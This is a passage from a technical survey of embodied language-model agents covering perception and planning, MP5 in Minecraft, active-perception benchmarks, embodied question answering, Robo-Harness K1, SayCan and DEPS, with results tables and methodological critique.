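If the biome turns out to be plains, the Patroller reports that the forest is missing, and the character keeps walking. The next check starts with an empty list, so a single view has to contain everything, and the agent cannot combine a pig on the plains with a forest it reaches a minute later. "Near" seems to mean little more than "in the same picture", since the questions in the printed examples are about what is present and never about how far apart things are.

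The sheep dialogue contains a small mistake. The agent meets a sheep in a forest, and the Patroller rightly continues the search, but the reason it gives is that the biome is not forest, although the Percipient had just answered that it was. The mistake does no harm here, but the Planner depends on such explanations when it has to repair a plan.

The loop also treats every answer as a fact, with no way to mark one as doubtful. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked Minecraft agents how confident they were in what they perceived and what they planned to do. Prompts that made the agents reason step by step brought their stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The agents still had trouble judging their uncertainty when several explanations fitted what they saw, which is common when an agent looks at a distant shape in the dark.

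Asking one question at a time helps the Patroller cover everything it needs. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, write the questions. It produced the right ones for 70% of the hardest tasks when it wrote them all at once, and for 100% when it wrote them one by one. The same change raised Vicuna-13B's figure from 45% to 80%.

MP5 chooses its questions carefully but has little control over what it sees. The "Find" action mostly moves the character straight ahead, and none of the ten actions turns it around to check behind it or walks it around a tree for a better look. Active perception includes choosing what to look at, what to ask about and what to move towards, but MP5 mostly chooses what to ask about.

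### Recognising the right scene

The first experiment has 16 context-dependent tasks at four difficulty levels, defined by how many facts the agent must check. The facts concern objects, creatures, biome, time of day, weather and brightness. An easy task is to find a tree, and a hard one is to find a tree in a forest at night. Qin and colleagues ran 50 games per task, in ten starting biomes with five generated worlds each, and limited each game to ten minutes of game time.

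The MP5 paper compares questioning with a simpler method, in which the vision model describes the picture once, as completely as possible. It also tests two replacements for MineLLM: GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, and LLaVA-1.5, a small open one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Vision model and method | Easy (1 fact) | Mid (2 facts) | Hard (3 facts) | Complex (4 to 6 facts) |
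|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineLLM, questions | 98.5 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| MineLLM, one description | 90.0 | 86.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4V, questions | 100.0 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4V, one description | 97.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 72.5 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, one description | 47.5 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper's main table has 82.5 for MineLLM with one description at the mid level, but the four task results behind it average 86.0, the figure in the supplement.)

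On the complex tasks, questioning adds 23.5 percentage points for MineLLM and 27.5 for GPT-4V. Each figure is based on 200 games, so chance is very unlikely to explain these gains. When both models answer questions, using the specially trained MineLLM instead of GPT-4V adds only 3.5 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. Questioning therefore improved results far more than the special training did, at least for anyone who could use GPT-4V.

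Minecraft training mattered a great deal for a small model, though. LLaVA-1.5, which has a similar design to MineLLM but no Minecraft training, failed every complex game with either method. MineLLM reached 80.0% even when CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, replaced the one trained on Minecraft videos. Qin and colleagues attribute LLaVA's failure to its training on real-world images, which look very different from Minecraft's blocky graphics.

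Much of MineLLM's gain on complex tasks comes from small differences in accuracy that compound over several facts. If it gets each fact right 98.5% of the time, and errors are independent, it should get all the facts right in about 93% of complex games. At 90% accuracy per fact, it would do so in about 61%. The actual results, 91.0% and 67.5%, are fairly close to these. GPT-4V doesn't fit this pattern. Its 97.5% on easy tasks would predict about 89% on complex ones with a single description, but it scored 60.0%. Its descriptions probably covered animals and trees well but left out or misjudged things like the biome and the weather.

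Qin and colleagues similarly explain the benefit by saying that a description written without a goal in mind may omit or misstate the facts that matter. This is plausible, but their comparison changes two things at once. Questioning focuses the vision model on what is relevant, and it also splits the work into several small calls. Listing all the conditions in a single prompt and asking which ones the picture met would have separated the two effects and used less compute.

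People judged each game by hand and counted two outcomes as failures: the agent had a view that met all the conditions but did not stop, or it stopped at a view that did not meet them. The paper counts everything else as a success. Taken literally, this includes a game in which the agent wandered for ten minutes without coming across a pig. Qin and colleagues also preset the biome and weather, because otherwise the agent might never encounter its target in the time allowed. These choices make sense in a test of recognition, but the 91% score does not measure how often MP5 can find a given thing in an ordinary Minecraft world.

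The number of facts is also only a rough measure of difficulty. The one task with six facts requires a pig on the plains with grass next to it, in the daytime, in sunny weather and with enough light. The last three conditions usually occur together, and MP5 scored 94% on this task, its best result at the complex level.

### From a log to a diamond

The second experiment has 25 process-dependent tasks, from mining a log to making a diamond pickaxe. Qin and colleagues grade them by the minimum number of smaller goals each requires, which is one to three at the basic level and 12 or 13 at the diamond level. The agent starts with nothing, in a random place, and has ten minutes of game time, or 12,000 steps. Dying counts as failure. Over 30 games per task, average success fell from 96.0% at the basic level to 88.7% at the wooden level, 76.0% at stone, 52.0% at iron and 22.0% at diamond.

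MP5's success rate drops most at the steps where the agent has to find ore underground. It made a wooden pickaxe in 80% of games and a stone pickaxe also in 80%, but obtained iron ore in only 60%. It smelted the ore in 57% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 50%, and found diamonds in 30%. MP5 did fairly well at crafting, where the order of steps matters most.

The diamond figure also depends on a simulator setting. For all 25 tasks, Qin and colleagues used a MineDojo environment with diamond as the target item, which they say is why redstone, another mineral, was harder to get (20%). In the normal game, redstone is much more common than diamond. The setting evidently made diamonds easier to obtain, although the paper does not report by how much. This may help explain how MP5 made a diamond pickaxe in 23% of games within ten minutes, less than half the time skilled human players typically need,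 though the simple craft command must also help.

### Taking the agent apart

Qin and colleagues reran these tasks with parts of the system removed or replaced, a test called an ablation. The table shows the average success rate in percent at each level.

| Set-up | Basic | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MP5 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 22.0 |
| No perception during planning | 92.0 | 86.0 | 68.7 | 45.3 | 14.0 |
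| No perception during execution | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as Planner | 95.3 | 86.7 | 42.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-70B as Planner | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B as Planner | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No Parser | 95.3 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No Knowledge Memory | 84.0 | 58.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No Performer Memory | 96.0 | 87.3 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 16.7 |
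| No Patroller check | 78.0 | 63.3 | 52.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| Items removed, with Patroller check | 87.3 | 76.7 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Items removed, no Patroller check | 70.0 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's main table swaps the labels of the two perception ablations. It assigns the row of zeros to the agent that plans without perception, and the row ending in 14% to the agent that acts without it. The accompanying text and the detailed table in the supplement give the opposite assignment. The copy of the paper on Qin and colleagues' project site has the same error. The text must be right, because the "find" action stops only when the target comes into view. An agent that cannot see while it acts never gets this signal, so it can't even collect a log.

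For the same reason, the zeros are not very informative. They follow from how the actions work, and any other stop signal, such as a simple detector for logs and ore, might have restored much of the performance. The planning result is more informative. If the agent doesn't look at the scene before planning, it may, for example, search for a pig that is already in front of it. Skipping this step lowered success at every level, but only by three to eight points. Qin and colleagues suggest that checks during execution catch many of the bad plans.

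The choice of Planner made a much larger difference. GPT-3.5-turbo almost matched GPT-4 on wooden tools, then fell to 42.0% at the stone level and 2.7% at the iron level. It got iron ore in 10% of games, compared with 60% for GPT-4. The two open models almost never collected a log. Qin and colleagues blame this on the long and varied text in the prompt. Getting a log requires very little planning, so the open models may have failed to write usable commands at all. If so, their scores are a poor measure of their planning.

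The Knowledge Memory, which stores facts, mattered far more than the Performer Memory, which stores past plans. Without the Knowledge Memory, MP5 never obtained iron ore, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the agent lacking information about where iron was likely to be. This is a little surprising, because GPT-4's training data almost certainly included information about iron ore, and it suggests that MP5 relies on having exact facts in the prompt. Removing the Performer Memory lowered diamond-level success from 22.0% to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance with 150 games, and success at getting redstone rose. The Parser was essential from the stone level on. Without it, the agent still mined cobblestone in half of its games but never made a furnace or a stone pickaxe.

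To test recovery from accidents, Qin and colleagues had the software remove items from the agent's inventory during play. According to the main text, this happened at the start of every new goal, but according to the supplement, it happened only in tasks of more than four steps. The main text's version fits the results better, because success fell even on the basic tasks. On wooden-level tasks, removing items lowered success from 88.7% to 76.7% with the Patroller's check in place. Without the check, success with items removed was 7.3%. When no items were removed, the check added only 25 percentage points at this level, so here it helps mostly by dealing with things that go wrong.

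Another printed dialogue shows how the check works. The agent tries to make a wooden pickaxe with two planks, but the recipe needs three. The Patroller reports the shortage, and the Planner adds a step that turns a spare log into more planks. This check doesn't use vision because the inventory arrives as text, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the comparison. The ablation is good evidence for checking results after each step, but it provides no evidence that a language model has to do the checking or that better vision makes the agent more robust.

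Even with the check, removing items cut diamond-level success from 22.0% to 1.3%. The agent can notice a missing plank and replace it, but replacements take time, and the delays probably add up when it has ten minutes to complete a dozen goals.

### Ready-made actions and untested combinations

Qin and colleagues did not run other agents on their tasks. They argue that the agents differ too much in what they observe, what actions they can take and when a game ends, which is a fair reason to avoid a ranking. But in the supplement they also state that only MP5 can solve context-dependent tasks, and they mark four other agents, including Voyager, as unable to. Without a direct test, that is a judgement based on the agents' designs. *Optimus-1* (2024) compares a later Minecraft agent with MP5 on the process-dependent tasks, but notes that MP5 crafts tools through a single control signal, with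 no mouse movements or clicks.

Qin and colleagues name two limitations: the system depends on paid access to OpenAI's models, and they tested it in only one simulator. The results are also difficult to reproduce because the released code leaves out the hand-written interface that carries out the actions.

That interface may have had access to more than the agent could see. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined the public code of several Minecraft agents, found that MP5 properly limits what its models see and what they can ask about. However, its controller uses the simulator's grid of blocks, including blocks hidden behind others, to pick places to walk to. It is uncertain how much this helped MP5. In the 3 × 3 × 3 cube that the MP5 paper describes, the only hidden blocks are right next to the character. And because the original interface is missing from the release,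 the published scores may come from different code.

Action code that uses information about unseen blocks can matter a lot when its range is larger. Yi and colleagues ran the same agents in the same worlds under two rules. The first let the tools use only what had been in the character's line of sight or what it had learned by acting. The second let them use every block within about 64 blocks in each direction, at any depth. Three mid-sized models from 2026 reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the first rule and in 76% to 94% under the second. Yi and colleagues also tested two models in an arrangement like MP5's, which limited what the model could see and ask but not what the tools could use. This alone recovered 70% to 98% of the difference in score. An agent can therefore pass a strict test of what its model sees while its walking code uses unseen blocks to search.

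MP5's two experiments also test the two kinds of difficulty separately. The context-dependent tasks need no crafting, and the process-dependent tasks set no conditions on the surroundings. For tasks that combine the two, such as digging up sand near water at night with a wooden shovel, Qin and colleagues provide screenshots and a video but no success rate. Newer agents still find such combinations hard. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Minecraft tasks that use fixed rules instead of human judges to check whether the agent has reached each milestone. Strong models completed many of the one-step tasks but did much worse when they had to discover hidden prerequisites and meet them over a longer game.

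## Active perception: choosing what to look at

Active perception, in which an agent chooses what to look at, ask about or move towards, is much older than language models. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, trace it to Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Martin Tenenbaum, a member of that team, wrote a 1970 dissertation on a vision system in which the computer adjusted its own camera as part of recognising objects.

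Ruzena Bajcsy's paper *Active Perception* followed in 1988. It treats perception as a problem of controlling how a system gathers data, based on how the system has interpreted the data so far. The 2016 review builds on this by defining an active perceiver as one that knows why it wants to sense something and uses that reason to choose at least one of what, how, when and where to sense. A camera that sweeps a room on a fixed schedule doesn't qualify, because its images don't affect what it does next.

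Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs a knife to make a Greek salad. It scans the table, and if it sees no knife, it moves to get another view or pushes things aside, since the knife may be behind a bowl. Software that recognises knives in photographs with 90% success would be impressive, but a robot that relied on it without checking would act on the wrong object one time in ten.

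In work on language models, "active perception" covers three abilities. An agent can ask questions about a fixed image, as MP5 does when it asks about animals, then blocks, then the time of day. It can move its camera or body to get a better view. It can also act on the world to reveal something that no camera angle would show, for example by opening a drawer to see inside. Success at questioning images is weak evidence of the other two abilities, because they involve getting information that the image doesn't contain.

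### What a look is worth

The standard method is to choose the action with the largest expected drop in uncertainty, less its cost. The uncertainty is the *entropy* of the agent's belief b over the possible states s:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. The value of an action a is then

value(a) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) H(b after a and o) − λ × cost(a)

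The sum is the average uncertainty that would remain after the agent saw the result o. The factor λ converts the cost, which might be in seconds, into bits.

Suppose a mug is in one of four cupboards, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If a robot opens the first cupboard, half the time it finds the mug and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, the remaining cupboards have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 bits, so opening the first cupboard reduces entropy by 1 bit on average. The same calculation gives 0.81 bits for the second cupboard and 0.54 for each of the last two.

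If all the cupboards are equally easy to reach, the robot should start with the first. If the first is across the room and carries a penalty of 0.5 bits, while the second carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot should start with the second, because its expected information minus the penalty is 0.71 bits, compared with 0.5 for the first. Reopening an empty cupboard gives no information, since the robot already knows what it will see. The robot should stop looking when no remaining look is expected to give more information than its penalty.

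The formula counts all uncertainty equally, so the belief has to leave out facts that don't matter to the task, such as the colour of the curtains. It also accounts for only the next step, so it can undervalue walking into a dark room, where the robot may learn nothing until it turns on the light. According to the survey in *I-Perceive* (2026), roboticists have mostly designed such methods for a single fixed purpose, such as building a complete three-dimensional model, whereas a household robot would have to look for whatever its current instruction requires.

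### What language models do instead

Instead of a table of probabilities, a language-model agent uses rough expectations from its training (mugs are more often in kitchens than in wardrobes) and the record in its prompt of where it has looked. These can substitute reasonably well for the formula if the expectations are accurate and the record is complete. The typical failures are stopping too early, searching the same place twice, and answering from expectation instead of from what it has seen.

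*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,081 tasks in simulated buildings, with questions such as whether one object fits inside another. The agent can take up to 30 steps to move, turn or handle objects before it answers. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, tended to commit to an answer early and with high confidence, however poor their evidence was. People, by contrast, looked for views that might prove them wrong, and changed their minds when they found one.

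Hong and colleagues also compared ways of supplying the views. Agents that explored did substantially better than models given a single picture. Models given 30 pictures from a random walk often did worse, although they saw far more of the room. When models received the pictures from a worked-out solution, they got most kinds of task right, though some tasks stayed hard. On the tasks they got right, the main problem had therefore been choosing actions rather than interpreting images.

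A model that notices information is missing may still fail to get it. *PhysVLM-AVR* (2025) scores the two abilities separately. A small, specially trained model correctly judged whether it had enough information 90.5% of the time, but gave the right final answer only 39.7% of the time.

Agents search the same place twice largely because they forget what they found there. *Theory of Space* (2026) had models explore several rooms and repeatedly tested their beliefs about the layout. The models' beliefs about the whole space were unstable, and knowledge they had gained earlier decayed.

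### Answering questions about a building

*Embodied question answering* tests whether an agent can learn enough about a place to answer questions such as "Where did I leave my paper bag?" *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,636 questions that people wrote about more than 180 real homes and offices. In the main variant, the agent receives a recording of someone's tour. In the exploring variant, which has 557 questions, the agent starts in a scanned building and has to move around it.

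A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human one. The correctness score is the average of (grade − 1) ÷ 4, as a percentage. The exploring variant also has an efficiency score, which multiplies each answer's credit by

l ÷ max(p, l)

where p is the number of steps the agent took and l the number in a reference tour. A perfect answer that takes four times as long as the reference earns a quarter of the credit. Majumdar and colleagues write that efficiency could in theory exceed 100%, because the reference tours are not the shortest possible. Their formula rules this out, since the fraction is never more than 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for finding a shortcut.

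On the recorded tours, people scored 86.8 and GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored 49.6. On questions about spatial layout, the models often did no better than a language model given no images. Scores have risen a lot since then. Wizwand's leaderboard *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames* lists Gemini 3 Flash at 76.8 and Qwen 3.5 Plus at 74.1. But this variant tests memory and image understanding, because someone else has already chosen where to point the camera.

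The gap is wider when agents have to explore, at least on the available scores, which come from older models. People score 85.1, according to *ReEXplore* (2025). On a sample of 184 questions, GPT-4V scored 41.8 for correctness and only 7.5 for efficiency. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) attributes the low efficiency to the agent exploring after it had seen what it needed, the opposite of the error in ESI-Bench. The paper's own method, Fine-EQA, was barely more correct at 43.3 but scored 29.2 for efficiency. *ReEXplore*, which gives the model lessons from earlier explorations, reports that success rose from 50.9% to 58.5% and the path-weighted score from 36.4% to 52.9%.

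An agent can answer correctly without looking. In the mug example, a robot that says "the first cupboard" without opening anything will be right half the time. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort a benchmark. The agent had to walk to a target object in a simulated house and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along the way. In 200 episodes it never reached the target and travelled about one metre on average, yet it answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% without images, given only the question, the choices and the name of the target room. Random guessing would score 33.0%.

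When Garg and colleagues gave the model pictures from the correct route, it scored 57.4%, so the agent had missed useful evidence. But this score is inflated, because some questions asked how many rooms the route passed through, and the number of pictures matched the right answer in 69 of 116 such cases. A model could therefore score well on these questions by counting pictures.

The agent's failure to get anywhere is less informative. It ran on a small four-billion-parameter model with no record of its past actions, and the software ended an episode if the agent stayed in the same position for eight steps, even if it was turning to look around. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes. A stronger agent would surely travel further, but the scoring problem would remain. Any benchmark of this kind should report how well the same model does without images.

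### Choosing the camera view

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that choosing views helps with physical tasks. In its benchmark, VA-Bench, a general vision-language model controls one or two simulated robot arms by giving distances and angles. It receives no object positions or depth readings. It can switch the camera between several viewpoints around the gripper and then shift, zoom or tilt it, but each camera move counts against the same budget as the arm movements.

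In the comparison condition, the model got five fixed views at every step and could not move the camera. The table gives success rates, in percent, over 280 episodes.

| Model | Chooses its own views | Five fixed views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 57.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.3 | 30.4 |
| Doubao 2.1 | 15.0 | 5.4 |

The difference was largest when the robot had to place something precisely. Qwen3.8-max put a cube in a bowl in 85% of episodes when it chose its own views and in 5% with the fixed ones. The difference was much smaller for picking up a single object, probably because the fixed views already showed the object well enough.

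The experiment doesn't settle why choosing the view helped, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open. The movable camera could get closer than any of the five fixed views, so some of the gain may come from sharper pictures of the right spot. Five images at once may also be harder for a model to combine than one. A simple program that always zoomed in on the gripper would be a useful third condition.

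VA-Bench has no human score, but an expert run completed every scene beforehand, so all of them are solvable. The best model succeeded 53.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. In a longer task with five objects per episode, no model finished any episode, though Qwen3.8-max placed 61 of the 100 objects in total.

Older and smaller models are much worse at choosing a view. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (2025) found that open models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B could not usefully choose a better position for answering a question. Training on a fairly small set of examples improved their choices, and the skill carried over from artificial houses to scans of real ones.

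### Looking again at the same picture

Some questions about an image can't be answered at a glance, even when everything is in view. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 such items. A model might have to count the closed loops in a tangle of ropes, follow a path through a maze, or find the shapes that differ between two panels. The shapes and positions are irregular, so a short description of the picture leaves out information needed for the answer.

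Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models tested in July 2026, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. More reasoning barely helped, raising GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6% as the cost per item increased nearly a hundredfold.

Models counted too few items, and the undercount grew with the true number. When tracing a path, they usually lost it within the first one or two steps. When comparing panels, they tended to answer that nothing differed, again answering from expectation.

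Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, but a simpler problem could explain the scores. A model usually converts an image once into a fixed set of internal codes. If these don't preserve the exact course of a rope, the model can't recover it by examining them again. The results with *coding agents*, which could write programs to crop, enlarge and measure the image, fit either explanation. The best agent, running on Fable 5, scored 50.6%, at a cost of $7.63 and about 14 minutes per item. The agents did well where a program could do the comparison, but they often failed to notice when their program had made a mistake, such as identifying a shadowed hedge as a path.

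### MineExplorer: finding out what the task requires

Ju and colleagues built each of MineExplorer's 813 Minecraft scenes from one to four linked tasks. The instruction may ask for a block without mentioning that the agent must first prepare a tool. They started with 3,382 simple tasks and removed more than half because they depended on rules specific to Minecraft. An agent has 1,800 steps, or three minutes of play, and sees up to 20 past frames.

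Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 41.1% overall. The table compares its results with the results expected if it completed each linked task independently, at its success rate on single tasks.

| Linked tasks | Success (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 60 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 47 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 36 |

The drop is much steeper than accumulated ordinary errors would explain, so the links themselves seem to cause difficulty. Lack of time is probably not the reason, because when Claude succeeded at a task with several links, it needed 107 steps on average, a small fraction of the limit. It mostly found the way quickly or not at all. Trouble with navigation was the most common problem among the failures that people reviewed.

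Memory also helps here, up to a point. Claude succeeded in 23.0% of scenes with only the latest frame, 40.8% with 10 frames and 41.1% with 20. Its success rate fell to 37.6% with 50 frames, and Ju and colleagues suspect that out-of-date images interfered with its decisions.

They also conclude from the higher perception scores that models perceive better than they reason. The scores are weak evidence for this because, as in SmartPlay, one failure lowers the score of every ability the task involves.

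People checked the scenes by watching recordings of Claude's attempts, and the main results list only models, so it is hard to say how far 41.1% is from human play. Newer models still struggle in Minecraft when the screen is their only source of information. In *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a different test in which the game keeps running while the model thinks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 30.3 out of 100 on the survival stages.

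### Robo-Harness K1: measuring on request

A robot may identify the right object without determining how far away it is. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an episode in which Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly identified a bowl and a plate, then swept the gripper back and forth across 14 cm while trying to centre it over the bowl. The paper's harness, K1, lets the model request measurements as well as movements.

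It offers four kinds of tool. One finds an object from a text description and outlines it in the image. Another measures depth and shape. A third tracks marked points as the camera or object moves, and a fourth suggests how the gripper could grasp an object. To locate a point, the model picks a pixel (u, v), and the software calculates

position = T × (D(u, v) × K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ)

Here D is the distance from a depth camera, K describes the camera's optics, and T converts from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. The result goes back to the model as text and as a label drawn on the image.

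Li and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated table-top tasks in which objects have swapped places or the task has changed, so that memorised movements fail. On 60 matched cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 16.7% with plain camera images and 71.7% with K1, while GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 63.3% to 93.3%. The gains were largest on tasks about spatial relations, where Gemini rose from 5% to 75% and Astra from 45% to 90%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. With K1, Gemini solved 34 cases it had failed without it, and failed only one it had previously solved.

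Gemini kept using the perception tools during the task. Over 180 episodes, about a quarter of its decisions were requests for perception, and nearly two thirds of these came after the first view of the scene. The extra perception lengthened Astra's episodes from 4.5 minutes without K1 to 7.3 minutes with it, and the simulation paused while Astra was reasoning.

But K1 also gives the model new information from a depth camera, different movement commands and memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from choosing what to measure. Removing one group of tools at a time, in 30 episodes each, gives some indication. Success fell from 70.0% to 56.7% without the depth tools, to 50.0% without the tools for finding objects, and to 40.0% without tracking. However, Gemini never requested the tracking tools. The software updated the marked points automatically after each movement,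 so the largest drop came from losing information the model hadn't chosen to look at. Comparing K1 with a version that supplied every measurement automatically would show how much the choice matters.

K1's record of past exchanges helped mainly by preventing repetition. With the last eight exchanges in the prompt, Gemini succeeded in 77.8% of 18 cases and needed 33 calls on average. With only one or two, it succeeded almost as often (72.2%) but needed at least 70 calls.

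The approach also worked outside LIBERO-PRO, with uneven results. On a real arm, Gemini completed eight of nine trials with K1 and one of nine with a simpler harness, although a person gave some guidance in one of the successful trials. In simulation, it stacked cubes every time with three different arms, but passed an object from one arm to another in only 5% of attempts. Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of 107 successful runs by Gemini. It succeeded in 44.2% of episodes from new starting positions, compared with 4.7% when trained on only the camera images and movement commands from those runs.

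Better measurements don't help an agent that responds to them badly. In one failed attempt to place a plate, the tools showed Gemini that it was still 6.7 cm off target. By then the arm was completing only 26% of each requested movement, and this later fell to 10%. That should have prompted a different approach or a new grasp, but Gemini kept requesting small corrections until time ran out.

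## Planning: turning a goal into steps that can be carried out

An agent that sees a room accurately still has to work out what to do in it. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clean the refrigerator. The agent has to interpret the goal by deciding what should be true at the end. It splits the goal into subgoals, such as holding a wet cloth and standing next to the refrigerator, and puts them in a workable order. For each subgoal, it chooses an action the robot can perform. It then checks the outcome and changes the plan if something has gone wrong.

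Agents can fail at any of these stages. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked language models to turn everyday instructions into exact goals. For "serve a meal", every model specified that the chicken should be on the table instead of on a plate, probably because that is how people talk. For having a drink, GPT-4o included an open freezer in the goal, although opening the freezer is only a step. When the models wrote action plans, they often omitted steps that people rarely mention, such as standing up before walking or opening a box before taking something out.

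Voyager, the Minecraft agent that writes programs, had trouble with the later stages. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes set out to craft a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. The GPT-4 call that checks results sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which doesn't work. Replanning doesn't fix a mistake like that unless the agent learns that its assumption is false, because each new plan will contain the same step.

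### SayCan: a step has to be useful and possible

A language model told "I spilled my drink, can you help?" may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with a fixed list of short skills, such as "find a sponge".

The language model in SayCan doesn't write the plan freely. The software calculates how probable the model considers each skill's description as the next line of the answer. A separate neural network estimates from the camera image whether the skill would succeed at that moment. It learned this from practice attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output can serve as a probability. SayCan multiplies the two estimates:

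score(skill) = P(useful | request, steps so far) × P(succeeds | current situation)

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, the software adds that skill to the steps so far, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest score. The table uses invented numbers for the spilled drink example when no sponge is in view.

| Skill | Useful (invented) | Would succeed now (invented) | Product |
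|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The language model's estimate alone would rank "pick up the sponge" first, but finding a sponge has the higher product. Once the sponge is in view, the two estimates for picking it up might be 0.60 and 0.85, and their product, 0.51, would probably be the highest. The rule ranks only candidates for the next skill, so any planning beyond that step has to come from the language model's estimate.

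Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when it ignored the estimate of success. Using the estimate therefore roughly halved the error rate, from 33% to 16%, although the paper's introduction describes this kind of grounding as nearly doubling performance. The estimate helped most when the right step depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding a can. On 11 such instructions, it raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. On long requests, most failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing only one of two objects.

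Robots often failed to complete a task even when the plan was correct. In a real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 60% of the requests. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them.

SayCan also keeps a poor record of what has happened, because it adds each chosen skill to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken, and only the camera-based estimates can reveal the problem. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this, and later systems put much more effort into handling failures.

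### Explaining errors, saving programs and recalling plans

DEPS, the Minecraft planner in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, uses a language model to explain failures and revise its plans. When the character fails at a subgoal, the software describes the situation in words, including the inventory and the biome. The model compares this description with what the subgoal requires, then generates an explanation of what was wrong with the plan (for example, that the character needed an iron pickaxe) and a new plan. The explanation stays in the prompt for later rounds.

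DEPS also has a *selector*, a small neural network that estimates how many time steps each available subgoal would take from the current position. If μ(g) is the estimate for subgoal g, the selector chooses g with probability

exp(−μ(g)) ÷ Σ exp(−μ(g′))

where the sum covers all the subgoals the agent could attempt next. It therefore favours the quickest one, such as chopping the acacia tree nearby instead of looking for an oak. Over 71 tasks, DEPS averaged 48.6% success with the selector and 39.4% without it. The best of the other language-model planners in the comparison reached 25.8% with the same movement controller.

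The next table shows the success rate of DEPS, in percent, by the number of times it may replan. With "no fixed limit", it can in practice replan for seven or eight rounds before the prompt becomes too long for the model.

| Tasks | No replanning | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | 28.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Hunting and food | 15.1 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
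| Iron items | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Success on basic tasks did not improve after five rounds, while success on iron tasks more than quadrupled in the last two or three rounds. Long plans probably contain several mistakes, many of which the agent discovers only when it reaches the faulty step.

The diamond figure, 0.59% before rounding, is a poor measure of planning. In a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no movement, DEPS got the diamond 50% of the time. If plans were equally good in both versions, the character carried out only about one good plan in 85 within its ten minutes. The estimate is rough because the two environments differ in other ways, but movement and search were much bigger obstacles than the recipe.

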